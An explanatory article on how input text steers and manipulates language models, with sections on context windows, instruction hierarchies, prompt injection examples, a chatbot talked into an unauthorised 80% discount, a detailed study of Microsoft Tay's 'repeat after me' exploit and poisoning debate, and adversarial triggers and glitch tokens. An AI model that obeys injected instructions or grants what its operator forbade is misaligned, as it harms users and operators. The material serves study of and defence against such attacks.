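# How Inputs Steer and Manipulate Language Models: From Microsoft Tay to Few-Shot Prompting and Prompt Injection

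## How the text a model reads determines what it writes

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a language model and software that passes the user's message to the model and displays the continuation as a reply. The model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and the text it is given together determine what it writes. The developer controls the weights, but the text comes from many people, and anyone who supplies some of it has some influence over the output.

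Companies rely on this influence to turn a general model into a maths tutor or a recipe helper with a page of instructions, and users can set a new task with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). Outsiders can also use it to manipulate a model. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users led it to post racist abuse. Assistants today sometimes follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document (prompt injection).

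### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). It is a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every neighbouring pair in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a symbol, and a later round may join it to "e". Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. As a rule of thumb, a token is three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equates 100,000 tokens with around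 75,000 words.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Let x stand for the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next piece of output, whoever wrote it. Let θ stand for the weights, and y for an output made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Then

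p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

The left side means "the probability of y given x, for a model with weights θ". The formula can also describe sequences other than text. *Exploring the Benefits of Tokenization of Discrete Acoustic Units* (2024) uses the same product for units of sound, and it also keeps the context and the weights as separate terms.

An invented example shows what the separation means. Suppose a model has to continue the words "The soup was" in a restaurant review, after two different openings:

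| Next word | After "One star. We waited an hour." | After "Five stars. We come every week." |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| bland | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| delicious | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| perfect | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| any other word | 0.35 | 0.36 |

θ is the same in both columns. Training set it once, on text in which one-star reviews tend to go on complaining, and the opening determines which of the patterns in that text applies. Delete the opening and its effect goes with it, because the model has learned nothing. "Delicious" also remains possible after the one-star opening, about once in a hundred draws, so a change of context shifts the odds and seldom guarantees a result. If the draw gives "cold", that word joins the context for the next step. Should "and" then have a probability of 0.5, the continuation "cold and" has a probability of 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.2.

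The context window limits how long the context can be. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* calls it a "working memory", distinct from the text the model was trained on. The limit, which includes the model's output, is up to one million tokens for Anthropic's current models. In May 2023, the company announced an increase from 9,000 to 100,000. A larger window is not equally effective throughout, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. Anthropic calls this decline "context rot".

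### What an assistant's context contains

By the time a question reaches the model behind a deployed assistant, a good deal of other text usually surrounds it. The context may hold:

- a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places at the start, often with descriptions of the tools the assistant can use;
- the user's messages, with anything the user has pasted in or attached;
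- the assistant's own earlier replies, which the software feeds back in at every turn;
- documents that a search step has retrieved;
- the results of tools, such as the text of a web page or the output of a program.

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for such contexts and sorts chat messages into four roles: system, user, assistant and tool. A role label shows where a programmer put a piece of text, which may differ from where the text came from. In that notation, a tool's result may appear in a tool message or a user message. The system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) puts passages from a knowledge base and details about the user into the system prompt, though its designers note that a user message would also have worked. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave,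 developers can submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never produced.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, some of it must be left out. The retrieval system just mentioned drops the oldest exchanges but always keeps the system prompt. ChatGPT favours the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts remain in the window. Text that has been dropped no longer affects the model's output, even if the user believes the assistant still "knows" it.

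Whatever survives reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Software marks whose turn it is with special tokens, which are reserved entries in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. The choice of marker is a convention, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that different model families use entirely different sequences for the same role. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a visitor's entry to a database through a channel whose contents the database engine never executes. A language model has no such channel, because its markers sit in the same sequence as the rest of the text and their effect depends on training.

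A model that has only learned to continue text may answer "Write a poem about frogs" with a list of further exercises, because that is how a school worksheet continues. To change this, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model further on examples and rankings from people, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human judges preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-weight model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. Most assistants have since had training of this kind, on text in the form of conversations, which gives them a strong tendency, stored in θ, to treat some parts of the context as requests.

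*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) uses 9,160 test items to measure how well models distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. One item asks the model to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, which ends with a stray question asking what a group of crows is called. The model should treat the question as part of the text and reply only "negative". Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, gave only the sentiment, while Microsoft's Phi-3 also answered "murder". A second version of each item moves the stray request into the instructions, where the model should answer it. The score is the share of requests that a model answers in the instructions and ignores in the data. A model that simply joined the two parts without marking which was which would behave the same way in both versions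 and score zero. None of the models tested scored high.

Training has improved since those older models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank system, developer, user and tool instructions when they conflict, and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. But the skill does not generalize far beyond the cases covered in training. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best of thirteen models got 42.7% right when instructions came with many levels of priority, even though OpenAI had claimed over 99% for GPT-5 on conflicts between two levels. Ordinary models learn to distinguish instructions from data only through training, but researchers have also tried to build the distinction into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word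 has a different internal form in an instruction and in a document.

### Three routes from words to behaviour

A person's words can change what a model does while they are in the current context. They change the input x but not the parameters θ, so their effect ends when the conversation closes or they fall outside the context window. The restaurant review works this way, as does every request a user types.

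A system can also store text and reuse it later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions among the product features that lie outside the model but still shape what users get. θ again stays the same, but x changes in later conversations because the software copies the stored text into each one, perhaps months after someone wrote it and without any notice on the screen.

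Finally, words can change θ by becoming training data. This usually happens through fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as further training after a model's main training. The people who wrote and ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues influenced the model this way. Their answers and rankings affect every later conversation with the model without appearing in its context.

The same remark can reach a model by all three routes if a user types it into a conversation, a memory feature saves it, and the company later trains on its chat logs. The offensive output that results can look the same in each case, but the fixes are very different. An operator can end a conversation or delete a stored note in seconds, whereas undoing the effect of training data means going back to an earlier set of weights or training again. Any account of Tay's failure therefore has to establish which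 route its users' words took.

### Steering and manipulation

Steering here means any change in a model's likely outputs caused by a change in its context, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also counts changes to the model's weights and internal representations, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompts with direct edits to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Such edits require access to the model's internals, while changing the context only requires writing text. Wu and colleagues note that changing the context often works better than the other methods, for instance for introducing or suppressing a particular concept.

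Manipulation is steering that defeats the purposes of those entitled to set the model's behaviour. OpenAI specifies in detail who is entitled. It ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by its system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that a user can override even by implication. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. (OpenAI revised the document containing this ranking in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concerns the ranking.) This is one company's policy, and who is entitled can differ elsewhere. For example, someone who runs a freely available model on a private computer is both developer and user, so there is no operator whose wishes they could defeat.

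A user who asks a model to talk like a pirate is steering it, because the request greatly changes the likely outputs, but this defeats nobody's purposes. OpenAI uses almost this example, and treats the request as overriding a guideline against swearing that it meant users to be able to override. But if a bank's system prompt requires formal English, the same request works against the bank, and an assistant that complies has let a user overrule a developer.

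The story of the false discount rests on the word of a British shop owner who posted a complaint on Reddit in early 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a customer persuaded the shop's chat assistant to grant 25% off, haggled it up to 80%, and placed an order for more than £8,000. The conversation lasted an hour, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026). The customer first tested the assistant's arithmetic, praised it repeatedly, and moved on to a hypothetical order. The assistant then produced a discount code that did not exist in the shop's system.

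This exchange defeated the purposes of the owner, who says that a person must approve every discount. The customer was a legitimate user, entitled to ask about products and request a lower price, but not to set one. The context probably helped him, because once the assistant had offered 25%, that offer was part of the text from which it produced its next reply. The owner's rule could counteract the offer only if it was also in the context. A rule that appears in a staff handbook but not in the system prompt is not part of x.

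A chatbot can produce an output that a business regrets without having been manipulated. Hughes (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it considered the offer too good. That offer was an ordinary error unless the customer's messages pushed the figure up.

A web page can contain instructions that its writer has no authority to give an assistant. In an example from OpenAI's document, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A line at the end of the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN", the American social security number, and forward whatever it finds to an outside address. Obeying would work against the user above all, but also against the developer who built the assistant to serve that user. Role labels don't help the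 assistant spot the instruction, because it arrives inside the user's message and looks like the user's words. OpenAI says the assistant should write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Zverev and colleagues describe an email program instructed to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. A man called Daniel writes to invite the recipient to a team event and asks for an email to confirm receipt, and the program sends one. Daniel was addressing a human reader, but this is still manipulation by the definition above, because the program did what its instructions forbade in response to text that had no authority over it. That stretches the everyday meaning of the word, but the test then depends on what the operator asked for and what the system did, which an investigator can usually check, rather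 than on what the writer intended.

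## Microsoft Tay, March 2016: what happened and why

Tay posted on Twitter under the name TayTweets and replied to anyone who wrote to it. Microsoft built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and made it write like a young woman of that age, with slang and emojis. Within a day it was praising Hitler. How its users caused this is still disputed, because Microsoft never explained it and the tweets support more than one explanation.

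### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay sent its first message, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of 23 March 2016. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that it offered jokes, horoscopes, a game of Two Truths and a Lie, and comments on users' selfies. Many users soon turned the conversation to race, feminism and Hitler, and members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots and tips. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported the next morning that Tay had denied the Holocaust and abused a prominent game developer. The developer was Zoe Quinn, a target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry.

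Shortly after midnight Tay posted that it would be back soon, since "humans need sleep now", and went quiet. It had run for about 16 hours. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put its output at more than 96,000 tweets, which works out at 100 a minute. (Neff and Nagy give a total of 93,000 for the end of April. Microsoft had deleted many of the worst by then, which may explain the difference.)

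Microsoft gave reporters two accounts on 24 March. In one, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), it called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In the other, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a post on the company's blog, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft has never said what the vulnerability was.

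On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to about 200,000 followers. Microsoft shut it down again and never brought it back. The company released a successor called Zo that December.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

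According to its website, Tay drew on "relevant public data" that Microsoft had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". The site also credited an editorial staff that included improvisational comedians (quoted in Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019, *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*). Lee mentioned "a lot of filtering", user studies and stress tests. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that the filters covered "vulgarity and the like" (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*).

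Tay had prepared answers for some topics. It gave safe, canned replies to questions about Eric Garner, a man killed by New York police in 2014. Several users who raised Gamergate got almost identical messages condemning it, so someone at Microsoft had probably written that answer, either before the launch or during the day.

Microsoft never published Tay's architecture, so little else is known about how it worked. The best evidence comes from XiaoIce, an older Microsoft chatbot in China. Neff and Nagy report that Tay used the same technology, and that both bots could store conversations, search them for similar situations, and use what they found to rank possible answers. If someone asks about the weather, the program looks up how people have answered that question before. A program that works this way mostly reuses lines that people have written, whereas the language models described above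 compose a reply token by token. Neff and Nagy took this description from public statements by XiaoIce's developers, and they say they do not try to explain Tay's inner workings.

If the description holds for Tay, a person originally wrote nearly every offensive reply, and the remaining question is when Tay picked up the words. They could have come from the user's own message a moment earlier, from other users during the day, or from material Microsoft had collected before the launch.

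### "Repeat after me"

A large share of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to "repeat after me", which made it post whatever they wrote next. BuzzFeed News describes one user who tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, so the user told it to "repeat after me" and dictated the remark. Evidently, the protection on that topic in ordinary conversation did not apply to dictated text. The Verge searched Tay's timeline and also attributed many of the nastiest tweets to copying. Neff and Nagy record that Tay repeated a white supremacist slogan on request. A picture game had a similar weakness. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and put a caption over it, and users sent it photographs of Hitler.

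None of this requires learning. Tay posted one user's words under its own name, and the program could have been unchanged when the next user arrived. This was still manipulation in the sense defined earlier, because Microsoft clearly had not meant to let strangers publish slurs through its account.

Three days after the launch, Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, proposed an origin for Tay's echo function in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016). Older chatbots often ran on AIML, a language for writing rules that pair a pattern in the user's message with a template for the reply. Thomas found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public copy of the rule set for ALICE, a free AIML chatbot. He inferred that Tay used ALICE or something like it, and that poor quality control had left an old echo rule in place.

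His own test shows only that chatbot writers had long been including echo rules. "Repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, did not work on ALICE. In the copy he found, the scripted reply is a refusal to play word games, and in the version he tried online, it was an ellipsis. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. A hand-written rule is still the most likely source of Tay's echoing, because the trick worked so reliably for so many strangers, but nobody outside Microsoft has seen the rule.

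### Learning from users

Most people who have heard of Tay have heard that it learned racism from Twitter. Microsoft's own statements encouraged this view. The company's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and Kati London, a researcher on the project, told BuzzFeed News much the same before the launch. BuzzFeed News concluded that Tay had picked up users' abusive language and begun to repeat it on its own. Within days, Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), an essay on who is to blame when a machine "learns to be evil", assumed this was true. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) still presents Tay to students as a bot meant to learn from its conversations.

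It is unclear what "learn" meant. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the website also promised that chatting would make the experience more personal. That suggests a profile of each user, which would affect only that user's later conversations. A pool of phrases shared by everyone would be far more dangerous, because one person's slur could turn up in a stranger's chat. Ftrain's *Tay, This Week's It Bot* asserts that Tay worked this way, copying bits of input into a database of stock phrases and rearranging them, but gives no source. Microsoft might also have retrained Tay's underlying model on the day's tweets.

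Alternatively, Microsoft may have been the one learning. Lee wrote that "we expected to learn more" from a larger audience, and a spokeswoman had told a reporter that the results would "inform future products". If so, Tay need not have changed at all on 23 March. But Neff and Nagy quote the head of the XiaoIce team boasting that his bot had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". If XiaoIce updated itself as it ran, Tay may have done so too.

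If Tay had been learning live from abusive users, people who had sent it nothing hostile should have received increasingly hostile replies as the hours went by. Its remarks about feminism are among the few public tweets that bear on this, and they don't show any such drift. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", equated it with gender equality, and posted "i love feminism now". The friendly tweet is dated 24 March, late in Tay's short run, when a day of abuse should have made such answers rarer. Tay's replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete and a transgender woman, also ranged from admiration to insult, and The Verge states that nobody had dictated the two it quotes.

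A single tweet cannot establish a trend, and the word "now" may refer to something the user had just written. But the mixture looks like the output of a program drawing on lines by people who disagree with one another. Those lines could have come from public data collected before the launch as easily as from that Wednesday's tweets.

### Offensive replies that nobody dictated

One user had a long, unremarkable conversation with Tay, in which Tay said "new phone who dis?" at one point. The user then asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The question mentioned Gervais and atheism but not Hitler. The answer reads as if a program had joined two or three fragments because their topics matched, with no way to check whether the result was true.

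Another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied "It was made up", with a clapping-hands emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* treats this as pattern-finding without understanding, which seems right. People who ask that question on social media are often deniers talking to other deniers, so a program that gives the most common answer may well give theirs.

On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review tweeted that they doubted Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, since it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music or Taylor Swift's. Tay replied with a crude line about Swift and rape. Again, the user had mentioned the name but nothing violent.

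The echo function cannot account for any of these replies, but Tay may have learned them from other users. The person in each conversation had not taught Tay the offensive part, but many people were writing to it about Hitler that day, and some may have taught it earlier. If nobody did, the lines were in Tay from the start. Microsoft's statement that it had cleaned its data is only weak evidence against this, because "It was made up" contains no word that a vulgarity filter would catch. Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator cited in MIT Technology Review, suggested filtering users' messages so that a word like "Holocaust" would trigger a refusal or a canned reply, which would have stopped the denial wherever it came from.

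We don't know how common such replies were. Reporters looked for the worst of Tay's 96,000 tweets. Even if only one in a thousand had been offensive without users provoking it, there would have been 96 for them to find.

### Data poisoning or a back door

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post whose full heading declares that Tay "Was Backdoored, Not Turned", puts the blame on the echo function alone. Its author says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. Users then posted screenshots of the last step only, so that Tay appeared to be speaking for itself. He compares the function to a payment terminal that a shop has left in test mode, where anyone who learns of the test card can go shopping with it. The abuse, he concludes, "had nothing to do with learning".

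That claim is too strong for his evidence. The sample he published was small and, as he says, not random. "Almost always" allows for exceptions, and among this many tweets there could be dozens. He dismisses the Gervais reply as an illogical sequence from "an invested attack", although The Verge describes the conversation as unremarkable. He also cites Thomas's post as scientific proof, when Thomas was making an inference about code he had not seen.

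MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, takes the opposite view. Its *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security teams use as a reference, classifies the case as data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the trained system misbehaves. According to PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the entry, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, and the attackers used "repeat after me" to fill that data with racist language. Tay's algorithms then "began to learn to generate reprehensible material", which Tay repeated unprompted to innocent users.

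On this account, abusers used the echo function to poison Tay. The account is coherent, but it assumes that Tay kept what users had made it repeat and drew on this material within hours, and nobody has documented either. The entry cites no tweet that passed from an abuser to an innocent user. The case also does not closely fit MITRE's general definition of *Poison Training Data*, in which the attacker embeds a hidden weakness that a particular kind of input activates later. No one has reported such a trigger in Tay.

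The disagreement would have mattered to a Microsoft engineer trying to fix Tay on the morning of 24 March. Deleting the echo rule would have left any poisoned data in place, and restoring the pre-launch version would not have helped if it already contained the offensive lines.

Microsoft could settle the matter by testing two saved copies of Tay, one from the morning of 23 March and one from midnight. Because the replies vary, it would need to ask each copy the question about the Holocaust a few hundred times, starting a new conversation each time. If the morning copy sometimes denies the Holocaust, the denial came from the launch material. If only the midnight copy does, Tay learned it that day. If neither does, something earlier in the user's conversation probably prompted the denial.

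Complete logs would be nearly as good. They would show when Tay sent each tweet and which message prompted it, so an investigator could count the offensive replies to harmless messages each hour and search users' earlier messages for odd phrases such as "the inventor of atheism". Outsiders cannot do this properly with Tay's public timeline because Microsoft deleted many of the tweets that matter most.

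Lee's apology leaves unclear whether users exploited a feature or Tay learned from them. His references to a "vulnerability" and a "specific attack" suggest a single exploitable feature, probably the echo function. But he also writes that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests learning. The safest conclusion is that the echo function produced many of the worst tweets and that some others had a different source. The simplest explanation for those others is that they drew on material from before the launch, since this does not require Tay to have changed within 16 hours. The evidence that Tay did change in that time consists largely of advertising and of statements made before anyone had investigated. MITRE's label may turn out to be correct, but MITRE presents it as a finding when it is still a hypothesis.

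### XiaoIce, the bot that stayed pleasant

Microsoft had released XiaoIce in China in 2014. People turned to it when they had lost a job or were heartbroken, and often told it they loved it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some coverage of Tay called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. Lee put its audience at about 40 million people. Neff and Nagy, citing the head of its development team, give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. The team's head also said that XiaoIce's stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations.

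Neff and Nagy write that the same code was sociable in China, as XiaoIce, and became a "racist sociopath" among American users, as Tay. They argue that a bot's behaviour must therefore depend partly on its interactions, not only on its program. If XiaoIce really had been learning from millions of users since 2014 and was still sociable, then learning from the public is not enough to make a chatbot offensive, and an explanation of Tay's failure must also include hostile users, weak filters or a feature like the echo function.

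The comparison is loose, though. Neff and Nagy call the code "functionally similar" in one sentence and "the same" shortly afterwards, and only Microsoft knows which is right. The two bots worked in different languages, presumably with different data, and there is no record of whether XiaoIce had an echo game. They also had different audiences, since Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public than Twitter. A prankster who gets a chatbot to repeat a slur in a private chat is the only one who sees it unless he posts a screenshot, whereas Tay posted the slur publicly.

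### Who answers for what Tay posted

Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but he also called the episode an attack, which casts Microsoft as the victim. Quinn wrote on Twitter that designers have failed if they do not ask how their product could hurt someone. Another critic, Sinders, argued that a bot that people can teach to be racist is badly designed, especially on a platform with a known history of harassment.

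Neff and Nagy studied public reactions to Tay by collecting 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April. Some users treated Tay as an innocent victim of people who had corrupted it. Others treated it as a threat and brought up the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy find both accounts unsatisfying because each puts all the agency on one side. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for cases in which people act through a program and the program's design shapes what they can do. The term doesn't settle who was to blame, but it describes Tay well whichever mechanism was at work, since even an echoed slur required a person to dictate it and a Microsoft feature to publish it.

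Suárez-Gonzalo and her colleagues do try to answer that. They began with the press, coding 56 news stories from thirteen digital newspapers. Twitter users were the responsible party in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. A third of the stories portrayed Tay itself as the injured party, sometimes as a "baby robot", while only 12% mentioned harm to the women and minorities whom its tweets had insulted. The researchers conclude that the papers had largely adopted Microsoft's version of events. (They give their period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the reports of the first week.)

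Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues then distinguish responsibility from accountability, which the newspapers conflated. They argue that everyone who contributed to Tay's behaviour, including users, shares responsibility for it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and in their view it falls only on those who designed and released the bot, though users are still accountable for their own messages.

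Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues report an argument by Matthias (2004) that the operators of a learning machine cannot fairly be held responsible for behaviour they had no means of predicting, which he called a "responsibility gap". In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) accept that such behaviour is unpredictable but still hold developers responsible. They argue that software that changes in response to its users always has this kind of vulnerability, and that its developers know this before they release it. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", they write, because developers know that something may go wrong, even if they don't know what, and can be blamed for choosing to release the software anyway.

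This seems the better argument, at least for a product that nobody needed to release that week. From it, Miller and colleagues derive four demands on the makers of learning software:

- they should control the environment in which it first learns, with volunteers in place of the general public;
- law and regulation should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people;
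- developers should be open about what they do not know about the system;
- testing, filtering and lead times should go beyond what is usual for other software.

All of this assumes that Tay was learning. If the echo function did the damage, the behavior that caused it was perfectly predictable. A tester could have found the problem in under a minute by typing "repeat after me" followed by a slur, which is Thomas's complaint about quality control. That would make Microsoft look worse, if anything, but the episode would then give little support to the claim that learning software needs special rules.

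One of their criticisms holds under every explanation. Miller and colleagues say that a professional developer should at least provide human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, and that this would have kept all of the offensive tweets from the public. It could have done so only if someone had to approve each tweet before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. At five seconds per tweet, nine people at a time could have kept up with the average rate, with a few more for the busy hours.

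## Adversarial and unusual inputs to a model that is not learning

The dispute over Tay is about whether its users changed the program or only gave it text. A model whose weights never change can fail just as badly when it receives adversarial or unusual inputs. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose because it causes an error. An unusual input is far from anything the training covered, and it can cause a failure without an attacker. Even a product name or a very long chat may be unusual enough to do this.

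Adversarial and unusual inputs can produce the same failure because training adjusts the model's weights θ until it does well on its training examples. On other text, the model still assigns a probability to every token, but training hasn't corrected those probabilities. An attacker searches for inputs where they are badly wrong, and an ordinary user sometimes reaches one by accident. The model can also make errors on familiar-looking text if it learned a shortcut that happened to give the right answers during training.

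### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017) tested for shortcuts of this kind in their paper *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

A program drafted the sentence in three steps. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a stock false answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park". Finally, it combined the altered question and false answer into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true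 answer. This left up to five versions, and Jia and Liang used the one that produced the model's worst answer.

They ran sixteen published models on 1,000 questions and gave the same task to people. The scores are F1 scores in percent, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one:

| Paragraph | Sixteen models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 75.4 | 92.6 |
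| with one distracting sentence picked at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| with the most damaging of up to five | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row is more worrying for anyone who runs such a system, because someone who picks a sentence at random needs no access to the model. The last row makes people look weaker than they are, since anyone who answers five versions of a question has five chances to make a mistake. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

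The models were largely matching words. Jia and Liang call this overstability, meaning that a model treats two sentences as equivalent because their words overlap, even though their meanings differ. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness, and can change their answer when pixels are altered in ways no person would notice. Grammar mattered little. When a search program could add any ten words, it produced gibberish that reused words from the question, and the average score of four models fell to 6.7%.

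Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang retrained one model with distracting sentences in its training data, and its score on the attacked paragraphs rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock false answers, the score dropped to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a short list of names. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a more general form of adversarial training gave BERT, a later model from Google, the best scores on the distracting sentences, but mostly because it made the model better at ordinary questions.

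### Strings that work on any input

Each of those sentences was tailored to one paragraph. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for short strings of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompanied. The search program started with filler words, worked out which replacements would make the chosen output more likely across a batch of examples, swapped them in and repeated. It changed x using the same kind of calculation that training uses to change θ, which stayed fixed here. The search requires a copy of the model or a similar one, but anyone can paste in the finished string.

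Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, models had to decide whether one sentence implied a second. Adding one everyday word to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy on true implications from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, including one the researchers had not used in searching for the word. In reading comprehension, the strings made a model give the attackers' chosen answer to nearly half of "who", "when" and "where" questions.

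Wallace and colleagues searched for a string of six tokens that would make OpenAI's language model GPT-2, the closest of their targets to a modern assistant, write racist text. They optimised the string on the smallest version, which has 117 million weights, and 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. The same string produced such statements 58% of the time in a version with 345 million weights, although it had not been optimised for that version. One recognisable word from the string, used alone, produced them in only 2 of 100 samples, so the effect depended on the combination of tokens. GPT-2 was not learning from anyone during this experiment, so an offensive reply that no user dictated is weak evidence that a chatbot, including Tay, learned it from its users.

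For some of the tasks, Wallace and colleagues could explain why the strings worked. In the training data for the sentence pairs, certain words appeared mainly in sentences that contradicted their partners, and the model had learned to associate those words with contradiction. Choosing words by that statistic alone, without the search, still brought one model's accuracy below 4%. The reading models relied on the type of question. When the researchers cut every question down to the single word "who", "when" or "where", the attack succeeded every time, which suggests that the models selected any name, date or place in the right surroundings. The researchers offer no comparable explanation for the GPT-2 string, which is nonsense to a human reader.

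### Tokens that training hardly touched

In 2023, Cooper and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that a set of tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. These are usually called "glitch tokens", and the best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". By their account, one effect was that GPT reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also gave varying outputs in GPT-3 at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and the output should be the same each time.

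*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces the problem to a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, by running byte-pair encoding on a smaller collection of text. A username that appears thousands of times in that collection becomes a single token, but if it hardly occurs in the training data, the model is barely trained on it. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, then stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero. When somebody types the name, the model receives an input it has learned almost nothing about.

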